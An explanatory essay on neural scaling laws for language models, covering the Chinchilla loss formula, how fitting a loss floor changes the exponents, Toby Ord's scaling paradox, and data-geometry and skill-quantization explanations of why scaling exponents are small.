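# Scaling laws as evidence about general intelligence: what exponents and variance terms can and cannot show

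## Scaling laws and the argument from them to general intelligence

In machine learning, a scaling law is a curve fitted to the results of many training runs. It describes how a model's prediction error falls as the model gets larger, trains on more data, or uses more computing power in training. Researchers have fitted such curves to image classifiers, speech recognisers and translation systems, but the best-known ones concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Laboratories use the curves to plan expensive training runs. Optimists and sceptics also cite them, often using the same few numbers, when they argue about whether building bigger language models leads to general intelligence.

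### Loss, compute and the three-term formula

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in real text.

The score for one prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of 1/2 gives a score of 0.69, and a probability of 1/100 gives 4.6. The loss is the average score over a long stretch of text. Because the logarithm is natural, its unit is the nat per token, and lower is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model guessing uniformly would have a loss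 of ln 50,257, about 10.8. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14 on the right token.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For each token, the model's prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about four more operations. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

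The formula that most of the debate now assumes comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here L is the loss, E is the floor, A and B are coefficients, and a and b are exponents. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor that has the true probability of every continuation. This loss is above zero because people's previous words do not fully determine their next ones. A/N^a is the additional loss of the best possible network with N parameters, and B/D^b is the further loss of the network that training actually produces after one pass through D tokens. Reading E as the unpredictability of text is a natural interpretation, but the fit itself only gives a constant that remains when the other two terms vanish.

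Two DeepMind models illustrate the formula. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula adds 0.05 nats to the floor for its limited size and 0.25 for its limited data, predicting a total loss of about 1.99. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term rises to 0.08, its data term falls to 0.16, and its predicted loss is about 1.94.

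People often describe scaling laws as straight lines on logarithmic axes. For this formula that holds only after subtracting the floor. Suppose data are so plentiful that the last term is negligible. Then L − E = A/N^a, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log(L-E) = \log A - a\log N,$$

a straight line with slope −a. The logarithm of L itself bends and flattens out towards log E. With the fitted values above:

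| Parameters | Excess loss (L − E) | Loss (L) | Fall in loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 0.774 | 2.464 | |
| 10^9 | 0.354 | 2.044 | 17% |
| 10^10 | 0.162 | 1.852 | 9% |
| 10^11 | 0.074 | 1.764 | 5% |
| 10^12 | 0.034 | 1.724 | 2% |

Excess loss shrinks by 54% from each row to the next. Fitting a power law to the total loss without subtracting the floor would give an exponent of 0.08 from the first two rows and 0.01 from the last two, although the exponent for excess loss is 0.34 throughout.

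When model size and data are both limited, excess loss is a sum of two power laws, which is not in general a straight line on a log-log plot either. It becomes one if developers always split their compute optimally between size and data. For a given compute C, the loss-minimising model size N is proportional to C^(b/(a+b)) and the loss-minimising amount of data D to C^(a/(a+b)). Both terms then shrink as C^(−ab/(a+b)), so excess loss follows a single power law in compute.

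### How researchers established the curves

Statistical theory had long suggested that error should fall as the number of training examples raised to the power −0.5 or −1. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested this at Baidu in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained models on subsets of each dataset, each about twice the size of the last, which used roughly 50 years of computing time on a single graphics chip. Error followed a power law in all four fields, but the exponents were mostly much smaller than theory predicted, and smallest for language modelling. Changing the network's design raised or lowered the error but did not change the exponent.

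Hestness and colleagues also described three stages of such a curve. At first the model has too little data to do better than guessing, then its error falls as a power law, and finally the error levels off at an irreducible minimum. They had seen the last stage only in toy problems, not in real applications. Their translation models of a fixed size also levelled off, but this was because the models ran out of capacity. In the three-term formula, a model with N fixed levels off at E + A/N^a, so a plateau in one experiment need not be the irreducible minimum, E.

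In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI focused on language and the transformer, the network design that nearly all large language models now use. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss fell along straight lines, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. They fitted these lines without a floor. They knew the lines had to level off eventually, since language is not perfectly predictable, but saw no sign of it in their data. They calculated that their equations would contradict each other at around 10^12 parameters and 1.7 nats per token, where the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allowed, though they considered the location of this point highly uncertain.

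Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models, added the floor, and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had put most of the extra compute into size. Chinchilla, the model that tested this advice, beat Gopher on a large range of tasks, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The advice held up in practice, even though *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed the confidence intervals around the fitted values.

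### The scaling hypothesis

Belief in scale came before the measurements. In *AI's Scale*, MacKenzie (2026) cites OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman as describing the founders' almost religious confidence that bigger networks would keep improving. The 2020 curves supported that confidence with data. A few months later OpenAI released GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. Its loss was close to what the curves predicted, and it could also pick up simple tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had trained it to do.

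The pseudonymous writer Gwern turned this into an argument about intelligence in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The strong form of the hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, training ever larger versions is enough to produce sophisticated behaviour, because such behaviour is the easiest way to predict sufficiently varied data. A weaker form, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, holds that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, and that each piece then benefits from scale.

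The strong form rests on what Gwern calls the pretraining thesis. Human writing depends on logic, causes, and other people's motives. A model learning to predict it picks up the easy regularities early, such as spelling and which words occur together. The remaining loss comes from harder regularities, and reducing it further requires something like the reasoning that produced the text. These reductions are tiny. By Gwern's estimate, a model that always gets a character's pronouns right improves on one that guesses by less than 0.02 bits per character of text. At 4.3 characters per token, the figure Kaplan and colleagues give for their corpus, that is at most 0.06 nats per token, about the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

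Gwern put human performance at around 0.7 bits per character and asked how anyone could say a model lacked understanding if it predicted text as well as people do. Hoffmann and colleagues have since reported a similar figure for Chinchilla, 0.667 bits per byte on a large collection of web pages, and a byte of English text is roughly a character. The comparison is loose because the human figure comes from different texts. But Chinchilla did not match people in general ability, so it's hard to see how a human-level loss could by itself show human-level intelligence.

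Gwern had doubts too, and had never found the thesis convincing as pure argument, because the necessary text might not exist or models might keep absorbing surface facts forever. It took GPT-3 to persuade Gwern. The blogger nost (2021) pressed this point in *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished draft whose claims nost no longer fully endorsed. nost grants that loss will keep falling, possibly to its minimum, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large fraction of human abilities. But this doesn't establish how fast a model gets smarter as its loss falls. If the abilities that matter appear only when loss is very close to its minimum, reaching them could take a hundred further orders of magnitude of compute instead of one.

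nost also expected larger models to remain weak at abstract reasoning, and that forecast has failed. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list among AI's recent products a finite-time blow-up proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. The question about rates is still a fair one, though. Current systems also owe a good deal to reinforcement learning and to long reasoning at the time of use, so their successes don't show how much a given fall in next-token loss contributed.

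### The argument as a chain

"General intelligence" has at least three meanings in this debate. It can mean breadth, the ability to perform well across a very wide range of cognitive tasks. It can also mean learning efficiency, the ability to acquire unfamiliar skills from little experience. In mental testing, it means a common factor, a single dimension behind scores on many different tests.

The inference from a scaling law to any of these passes through five claims.

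1. The fit is right: the formula and its constants describe the training runs that researchers have made. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, caution that exponents can change with how one prepares the data, and that the power-law form may itself be an artefact of overly constrained fits.
2. The fit extrapolates to models that nobody has yet trained. GPT-3 is evidence for this, over a limited range. Against it stand the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues found in their own equations and the finite supply of human text. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adds that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving its full causal mechanism, and without a mechanism it is difficult to know where the law stops holding.
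3. Lower loss means better performance on tasks. Kaplan and colleagues left this open as something to investigate.
4. Performance on tasks reflects one general ability, as opposed to many separate skills that happen to improve together.
5. That ability is general intelligence, in whichever sense the speaker has in mind.

Public statements often skip several of these at once. MacKenzie quotes Altman's claim, from February 2025, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The training part of this claim follows from a scaling law if intelligence is defined as −log(L − E). When excess loss is proportional to C^(−k), −log(L − E) equals k log C plus a constant, so it grows with the logarithm of compute. The scaling law doesn't justify choosing this measure over another. If intelligence were defined as 1/(L − E), the same data would show it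 growing as a power of compute. Genewein and colleagues accordingly treat the growth of compute as easier to forecast than its translation into capability.

### The pessimistic argument needs the same links

Sceptics often start by pointing out that the exponents are small. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) gives a typical range of 0.05 to 0.10 and argues that progress at this rate, though it never reaches a hard limit, is unsustainable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly observes that each doubling of model or dataset size lowers the loss by only a few per cent.

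The fit and its extrapolation are enough to support these claims about how much scale a lower loss requires. The further conclusion, that such models will therefore not reach general intelligence, depends on the remaining steps of the argument as much as the optimist's conclusion does. A 5% fall in loss is a small step in ability only if ability moves roughly in proportion to loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in capability. In the table above, going from 10^10 to 10^11 parameters lowers the loss by 5% and the excess loss by 54%, and the fit can't determine which percentage, if either, tracks ability. If tasks don't share a general ability, or if that ability isn't general intelligence, then slow improvements in loss provide as little evidence about general intelligence as fast ones would.

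One kind of scepticism escapes this. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) argues on conceptual grounds that the architecture of neural networks is insufficient for genuine understanding at any scale. Exponents are irrelevant to someone who accepts that argument, because a steeper curve would not answer the objection.

### What "variance" refers to

Arguments about scaling also conflate several quantities called variance. Variance is a spread around an average, so the term is unclear unless one says what varies. The floor E, which people sometimes call noise, reflects the unpredictability of the text and would remain if every model behaved identically. It is not one of the four kinds of variance below.

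Variance across training runs is the spread in loss from training the same design from different random starts. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it at roughly 0.02 nats, about a third of the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. The textbook trade-off between bias and variance is a related idea. As Lavie and colleagues describe it, a model that is too simple has high bias, an error that persists whatever sample it trains on, while a model that is too flexible for its data fits the noise in its particular sample and so has high variance. Very large networks often avoid this high variance.

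Variance across repeated answers describes how much one trained model's answers to the same question differ. They can differ because language models usually choose each token at random according to their predicted probabilities. A model that makes the same mistake every time has a bias, while one whose mistakes differ from answer to answer has variance. Two training runs may reach nearly the same loss even if each resulting model gives widely varying answers to a hard question.

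Variance around a fitted curve measures how far the observed losses fall from it. It can be very small, as in the translation models of fixed size for which Hestness and colleagues report a typical relative error below 0.6%. It can also be uneven across the range. Hoffmann and colleagues found larger misses among their low-compute runs and chose a fitting method that gives such outliers less weight. A tight fit is good evidence about the range the runs cover but much weaker evidence about what lies beyond it.

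Variance across models on many tests is the spread of scores when many models take the same set of tests. If the models that do well on one test also do well on the others, a single general factor can account for most of this spread, which bears on whether the tasks reflect one ability. So a claim that something "explains most of the variance" may refer to a curve that passes close to its data points or to a strong general factor, and neither implies the other.

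## How fast loss falls: reading the exponent

The complaint that scaling exponents are small is a complaint about cost, and the cost follows from the exponent in one step. Suppose a quantity x falls as a resource R grows, with x = kR^(−g), where k is the coefficient and g the exponent. Halving x requires a larger amount R′ such that

$$\frac{kR'^{-g}}{kR^{-g}} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{R'}{R} = 2^{1/g}.$$

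The coefficient cancels, so the tenth halving of x requires multiplying the resource by the same factor as the first. Dividing x by m instead of 2 requires multiplying the resource by m^(1/g).

Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.050 for loss against the least compute that could have reached each loss. Since 1/0.050 is 20, halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Because the exponent is inverted and then used as a power, a small change in it changes this factor a lot. Kaplan and colleagues also report an exponent of 0.057 for the compute they actually used, with a fixed amount of text per parameter update, which gives a factor of about 190,000.

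Liu and Gore (2026) give a much larger exponent, 1/6, in *Neural Scaling Universality*. When compute C is split optimally between model size and data, their formula for the loss is L = L₀ + c/C^(1/6), where L₀ is the floor. Halving the power-law term therefore takes 2^6, or 64, times the compute. The 1/6 comes from putting a = b = 1/3 into the expression ab/(a+b) from the three-term formula, where a and b are the exponents for model size and data. They trace these two exponents to generic features of the network and its training. The exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted give 0.154 in the same expression, close to 1/6 (about 0.167). Liu and Gore also checked their prediction on reconstructed losses from the Chinchilla experiments and on Farseer, a separately trained family of models. In both, the lowest loss at each level of compute followed the predicted curve well.

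| What falls | What grows | Exponent | Factor needed to halve it | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss, no floor fitted | Compute | 0.050 | 1,050,000 | 3% |
| Total loss, no floor fitted | Parameters | 0.076 | 9,100 | 5% |
| Total loss, no floor fitted | Data | 0.095 | 1,500 | 6% |
| Excess loss, Chinchilla fit | Compute | 0.154 | 90 | 10% |
| Excess loss, one-sixth law | Compute | 0.167 | 64 | 11% |

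The figures of a million and 64 refer to different quantities. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss, while Liu and Gore's exponent applies only to the loss above the floor. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* treats exponents of 0.05 to 0.10 as typical, which matches the first three rows.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) includes a survey of published exponents for compute, and most of the apparent disagreement among them comes from whether a study fitted a floor. Nearly all the studies that fitted no floor found about 0.05. Chinchilla's much higher exponent of 0.154 was fitted with a floor, and a pure power law through the same training runs also gives about 0.05. For GPT-4 and its smaller test models, OpenAI published a graph of losses but not the constants of the curve, so the researchers read the points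 off the graph and fitted them both ways. Without a floor, the exponent is 0.067, and halving the loss takes about 31,000 times the compute. With a floor, the exponent is 0.120, and halving the loss above the floor takes about 320 times the compute. The curve with a floor accounts for 99.99% of the variance across the points, and the curve without one for 96%.

### Total loss flattens while excess loss keeps falling

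The two kinds of exponent are related by a short derivation. Let total loss be L = E + kC^(−g). Its local slope on logarithmic axes is the exponent that a pure power law would need in order to match the curve at one point:

$$-\frac{d\ln L}{d\ln C} = \frac{g\,kC^{-g}}{L} = g\,\frac{L-E}{L}.$$

The local slope is the exponent for excess loss, g, multiplied by the share of the total loss that is excess. If g is 1/6, the floor is 1.7 and the total loss is 2.0, then the excess is 0.3, or 15% of the total. The local slope is therefore 0.025.

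| Compute | Excess loss | Total loss | Local slope of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.300 | 2.000 | 0.025 |
| 64× | 0.150 | 1.850 | 0.014 |
| 4,096× | 0.075 | 1.775 | 0.007 |
| 262,144× | 0.038 | 1.738 | 0.004 |

Excess loss halves from each row to the next, while total loss barely changes. No amount of compute could halve the total loss, because that would bring it to 1.0, which is below the floor. Yet anyone who mistook the measured slope of 0.025 for the exponent of a pure power law would conclude that 2^40 (about a trillion) times the compute would be enough.

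On this curve the local slope is 0.05 where the total loss is about 2.43, so an exponent of 0.05 for total loss and one of 1/6 for excess loss can both describe the same stretch of the curve. Their predictions diverge when extrapolated. A blog post, *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, writes Kaplan's law, which has no floor, and Chinchilla's, which has one, as functions of compute alone, with the constants adjusted to make them comparable. Kaplan's law predicts a loss of 2.64 at 10^20 operations and 2.10 at 10^22, close to Chinchilla's 2.61 and 2.14. At 10^24 Kaplan's law predicts 1.66, already below Chinchilla's floor of 1.69, while Chinchilla's predicts 1.91. At 10^30 the predictions are 0.83 and 1.72.

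Some current models appear to be well into the flat part of the curve. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from publicly released models to a working floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text. The lowest loss in its comparison is 0.638, for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base. Only about 7% of that loss is excess, so if g is 1/6, the local slope is about 0.012 and doubling the compute would lower the total loss by less than 1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a loss of 0.682 in the same setting, so Kimi's total loss is 6% lower and its excess loss is half as large.

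That "half" depends on the assumed floor. If the true floor were 0.5 bits per byte, Kimi's excess loss would be only 24% lower. Anyone can measure a model's loss, but calculating its excess loss requires an extrapolated estimate of the floor. Errors in that estimate matter more as the model gets closer to the floor.

### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worked out the pessimistic reading in *The Scaling Paradox*, a January 2025 essay for the research organisation Forethought. The paradox is that AI improved very quickly through scaling, even though the laws that inspired the scaling describe very poor returns.

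Ord starts with a graph that OpenAI published for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The model's accuracy on a hard high-school mathematics contest rises in a straight line as compute grows, both in training and in answering. But the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute required by a constant factor. Computer scientists usually regard needing exponentially more resources for linear gains as a sign of brute force. Ord sees the same pattern in the GPT series. Ord remarks that in most of life one would hope for a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources, which is roughly how much more compute GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used than the model before.

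Both axes of the graphs by Kaplan and colleagues are logarithmic, and the plotting software stretched them so that each line runs from one corner to the other. The steepness on the page is therefore meaningless, and with equal scales the lines would look nearly flat. The numbers on the axes show that cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute.

To make this intuitive, Ord defines accuracy as 1/loss, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. If loss falls as C^(−0.05), accuracy a grows as C^(1/20), and turning this around gives

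$$C = k\,a^{20}.$$

By the same method, data must grow as the 11th power of accuracy and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow as a polynomial in its size, but the powers they meet in practice are rarely above 3. Ord concludes that they would rarely call a problem tractable if those resources grew as the 20th power. He considers the Chinchilla results even less favorable, because their curve of loss against compute bends on logarithmic axes, so the required compute grows faster than any fixed power of accuracy. Ord cites estimates that better algorithms divide the compute needed by about three each year, but this lowers only the constant factor, not the exponent.

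Ord resolves the paradox by distinguishing progress per unit of compute or per dollar, which is poor and probably getting worse, from progress per year, which has been impressive because companies could multiply their spending so quickly. Early believers such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei saw that there was a lot of room to spend more, and that the prize, perhaps the automation of more than half of human labour, could justify vast spending. Financial returns might also rise much faster than the technical measures. Ord therefore does not conclude that scaling was a mistake, though he describes the laws themselves as "poor but predictable scaling". Ord adds that people reach general intelligence without reading the internet, so a far more efficient method of learning must be possible.

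### What survives subtracting the floor

Ord's warning about the axes survives. It applies to any graph with logarithmic scales, including graphs of excess loss.

The claim of diminishing returns still holds in a weaker form. If accuracy means 1/(L − E), the one-sixth law gives C = k·a^6. The sixth power is well above the powers of 2 or 3 that Ord treats as normal, and 64 times the compute is still a large increase for one halving of L − E. But quadrupling this accuracy takes about 4,000 times the compute with a 6th power, compared with about a trillion times with a 20th.

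In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord claimed that each further halving of the error "that's remaining" takes another factor of a million in compute. This is wrong whether "error" means excess loss or total loss. Halving the excess loss takes a factor of 64 by Liu and Gore's law and about 90 by Chinchilla's. For total loss, a million is too low. Kaplan's law puts the next halving, from 3 to 1.5, at around 10^25 operations, which is less than Ord's figure for GPT-4, but if the loss has a floor of 1.7, no budget reaches 1.5.

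Ord's remark about Chinchilla is right for total loss but misleading for excess loss. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a slight curvature in the relation between compute and loss, but any floor produces curvature, so this alone is not evidence that learning has slowed. Accuracy defined as 1/loss also has a ceiling. With a floor of 1.7, an ideal predictor would score 1/1.7, or about 0.59. The compute required grows without bound as accuracy approaches 0.59, because no predictor, even a superintelligent one, can do better.

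Kaplan and colleagues give a good reason to prefer excess loss. They describe adding a string of random tokens to every text the model sees. No model can predict random tokens, so the loss rises by a constant, although the model has become no worse at anything. If the constant is 2 nats, an improvement from 2.0 to 1.9 becomes one from 4.0 to 3.9, and Ord's accuracy rises by 2.6% instead of 5.3%. The excess loss falls from 0.3 to 0.2 in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that distance from the noise floor would be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might be a significant improvement in quality. Their own exponent is still for total loss. Their estimate of the floor, about 1.7 nats per token, was rough and highly uncertain, and they did not subtract it.

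*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that a model's expected loss, L, equals the entropy of the text, E, which is the loss of an ideal predictor, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. The excess loss, L − E, is therefore this divergence, which is the average, over real text, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's. Suppose a judge who knows both sets of probabilities reads genuine text and weighs whether it came from the true source or the model. The evidence for the true source grows on average by L − E nats per token. At an excess of 0.3, the judge reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about 10 tokens, since ln 20 is about 3. Halving the excess doubles the number of tokens needed to about 20. On the one-sixth law, the length of text needed to reach the same odds therefore doubles with every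 64-fold increase in compute.

The identity holds for the true entropy, and the fitted floor might differ from it. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) equate the two only by assuming that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could match the true distribution exactly.

Better algorithms mostly behave as Ord describes. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* compares five optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters in training, and finds nearly identical exponents at large scale, so the better ones save a roughly constant fraction of compute. Liu and Gore likewise expect new designs to change coefficients but not exponents. There is at least one large exception, which is a change in how compute is split between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues advised making data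 grow with compute as C^0.27. In the three-term formula, the data term then falls only as C^(−0.28 × 0.27), or C^(−0.076), and it dominates the excess loss at large budgets. The split that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended gives C^(−0.154), which roughly doubles the exponent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that, for budgets around 10^23 operations, the compute saved by switching is approximately a power law in compute rather than a fixed factor. This may be a one-off, since the switch corrected an inefficient split and the new one is already optimal within the formula.

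Ord distinguishes progress per resource from progress per year, which can be fast even when progress per resource is slow. He cites an estimate that training compute grows fourfold each year. At that pace, Kaplan's law would halve total loss in ten years, after about a millionfold increase in compute, if there were no floor. The one-sixth law would halve excess loss in three years, after a 64-fold increase. Including the threefold yearly gain from algorithms shortens these times to about 5.6 and 1.7 years. The exponents are the same in all these figures. Progress is quick because spending grows quickly, and a scaling law doesn't show how long that growth can last.

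### One improvement on several scales

Subtracting the floor removes one arbitrary choice from Ord's measure, but taking the reciprocal is arbitrary too. Converting from nats to bits, or from loss per token to loss per byte, multiplies every loss on a given text by a constant, so percentage changes and exponents don't change. Taking a reciprocal, a logarithm or an exponential does change them. The example below uses a single improvement, from 2.0 to 1.9 nats per token, with a floor of 1.7.

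| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 2.0 | 1.9 | down 5% |
| Ord's accuracy, 1/L | 0.500 | 0.526 | up 5% |
| Typical probability of the right token | 0.135 | 0.150 | up 11% |
| Excess loss | 0.3 | 0.2 | down 33% |
| 1/(excess loss) | 3.3 | 5.0 | up 50% |
| Probability of a 1,000-token text | e^(−2000) | e^(−1900) | multiplied by e^100 |

The last row follows from the definition of loss. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a text of 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 has a probability of e^(−2000). Lowering the average loss by 0.1 multiplies that probability by e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43.

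The factor of e^100 depends on the length of the text, which has nothing to do with the model, so it does not show that the model became e^100 times better. For a single token, the factor is only 1.11. The new probability is also still e^200 times lower than the ideal predictor's. Calling the improvement "only 5%" is no better founded. Both figures correctly describe the same change. In every row, that change takes (0.3/0.2)^6, or about 11, times the compute under the one-sixth law.

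The same freedom undermines the comparison with tractable and intractable problems. When computer scientists say that an algorithm takes polynomial time, they mean polynomial in the length of the input, which is fixed before anyone chooses an algorithm. Loss has no natural size of this kind, so the growth rate depends on how we define one. Under the logarithmic measure behind Altman's claim, the compute required grows exponentially, as in Ord's case, while under the measure 1/(L − E)^6, the one-sixth law makes it grow in direct proportion. Choosing between these definitions requires evidence from outside the curve about what people can do with a model at each level of loss.

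### Predictable returns, unknown value

An exponent lets developers forecast returns in one stated unit, here loss, and the forecasts can be good. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal code from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Each further unit of compute reduces loss by less than the one before. Zhao points out that when exponents are small, multiplying compute many times over reduces loss only modestly, so how developers split a budget matters a great deal.

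*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the three-term Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and used it to predict larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. A claim that loss is predictable therefore applies to a particular formula over a particular range. The success of the GPT-4 forecast, which one laboratory made for its own series of models, doesn't by itself justify the same confidence in other formulas or in a curve extended by another factor of a million.

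The exponent does not show how useful a given improvement in loss is. Henighan and colleagues trained models to generate images, then trained them further to classify photographs. Classification kept improving as a power law in model size, even beyond the size at which the loss for generating images had begun to flatten. They suggested that much of the meaning in an image may lie in the last few bits of loss. Text might behave differently, but the result shows that larger models can keep getting more useful even as the loss curve flattens.

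The opposite can also happen. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord recalls press reports that OpenAI was disappointed by GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's compute. He acknowledges that the story is disputed. Under the one-sixth law, ten times the compute lowers excess loss by 32%, which would reduce the total loss of the model in the table from 2.0 to about 1.9. If that happened and users hardly noticed, the money might have been badly spent even though the scaling law held.

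Ord does not treat the small exponents as a forecast about general intelligence either. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years, and considers it already debatable whether current systems count as artificial general intelligence. These views are compatible with compute growing as the 20th power of accuracy, because the exponent determines only how much more compute each halving of loss requires, and Ord does not claim to know how many halvings general intelligence would take.

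## What sets the exponent: data, architecture or learner

A small exponent is evidence against language models only if it reflects a property of the models. Many theorists attribute its value to the data. If they are right, a much more capable learner trained on the same text might improve no faster with scale. Others derive the exponent from the network's design, in which case a different design might have a larger one.

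### The geometry of the data

Real data vary in far fewer ways than their format allows. A small photograph consists of thousands of numbers, but random numbers almost never look like a photograph. Photographs lie near a curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible images. The number of independent directions along that surface is the intrinsic dimension, d.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that a network uses its parameters to divide the data manifold into small cells and fits a simple function within each. On this account, the scaling exponent follows from how the network divides and fits the manifold.

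1. Covering a d-dimensional surface with cells of width r takes about r^(−d) cells. If each cell uses a fixed number of parameters, N parameters allow a width proportional to N^(−1/d).
2. Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces. Within a cell, a flat piece misses a smooth function by an amount proportional to r².
3. Excess loss grows as the square of this miss, so it is proportional to r⁴.
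4. Substituting for r gives an excess loss proportional to N^(−4/d).

Halving r takes 2^d times as many parameters. If d is 50, a single halving spans 15 orders of magnitude in N, which would also explain why the curves stay straight for so long.

To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan built random "teacher" networks that responded to between 2 and 19 inputs, and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' internal activations. Four divided by the fitted exponent was close to d for both the students and small image classifiers.

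The theory fitted language poorly. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076 for model size, which implies a d of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a d of more than 90 in a small GPT-2 model. This doesn't refute the theory, because 4/d is strictly a lower bound on the exponent, and a network can learn a function with simple structure faster. But a d of 90 gives a bound of 0.044, which only weakly predicts 0.076. The gap is wider with a fit that includes a loss floor. The theory concerns the excess loss above that floor, for which Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.34, implying a d of only about 12.

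In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) applied the same reasoning to the amount of data, D, since the distance from a new example to its nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d). They then tested how changing the data affected the exponent. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs, into broader categories made the task easier without changing the images. This changed the network's performance but had no visible effect on the exponent. Adding random noise to the images in CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, changed the exponent considerably. Switching to another dataset also changed it.

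In these experiments, the exponent depended much more on the input images than on the labels. Bahri and colleagues suggest that the networks mostly learned the structure of the images, whatever the labels were. The relation between the exponent and 4/d was unclear on ordinary image datasets, so the evidence for that specific formula is weaker.

If geometry sets the exponent, two learners with equal exponents have simply found surfaces of the same dimension, d, in the data. The learner still matters a little, because researchers measure d inside a trained network, and Sharma and Kaplan expect the best network designs to be those that find the smallest d.

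### Skills in order of frequency

A second explanation treats text as a collection of separate skills and facts, some needed constantly and others almost never. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, call these units "quanta" and assume that a model either has one or lacks it. Suppose that text calls for skill number k with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), that a model learns the skills in order of frequency, and that each skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever the text calls for it. After n skills, the excess loss comes from all the skills the model still lacks:

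$$L_n - E \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+a)} \;\approx\; \int_n^\infty k^{-(1+a)}\,dk \;=\; \frac{n^{-a}}{a}.$$

The excess loss therefore falls as n^(−a). If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so a is also the exponent for model size in the three-term formula.

To derive the exponent for data, suppose a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill. The number of examples of skill k in a corpus of D tokens is roughly proportional to D × k^(−(1+a)), so the last skill the model can learn is skill n, where n is proportional to D^(1/(1+a)). Substituting this into n^(−a) gives a data exponent of b = a/(1+a).

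Published fits provide a check on this relation. Chinchilla's a of 0.34 implies a b of 0.25, but the fitted value is 0.28. Kaplan's a of 0.076 implies a b of 0.071, but the fitted value is 0.095. Both predictions are somewhat low, consistent with the observation in *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) that the model usually underestimates the exponent for data or training steps.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that satisfies their assumptions. In each of its 500 subtasks, the network must determine whether a particular set of three bits contains an odd number of ones, and the frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly, with roughly the predicted exponents.

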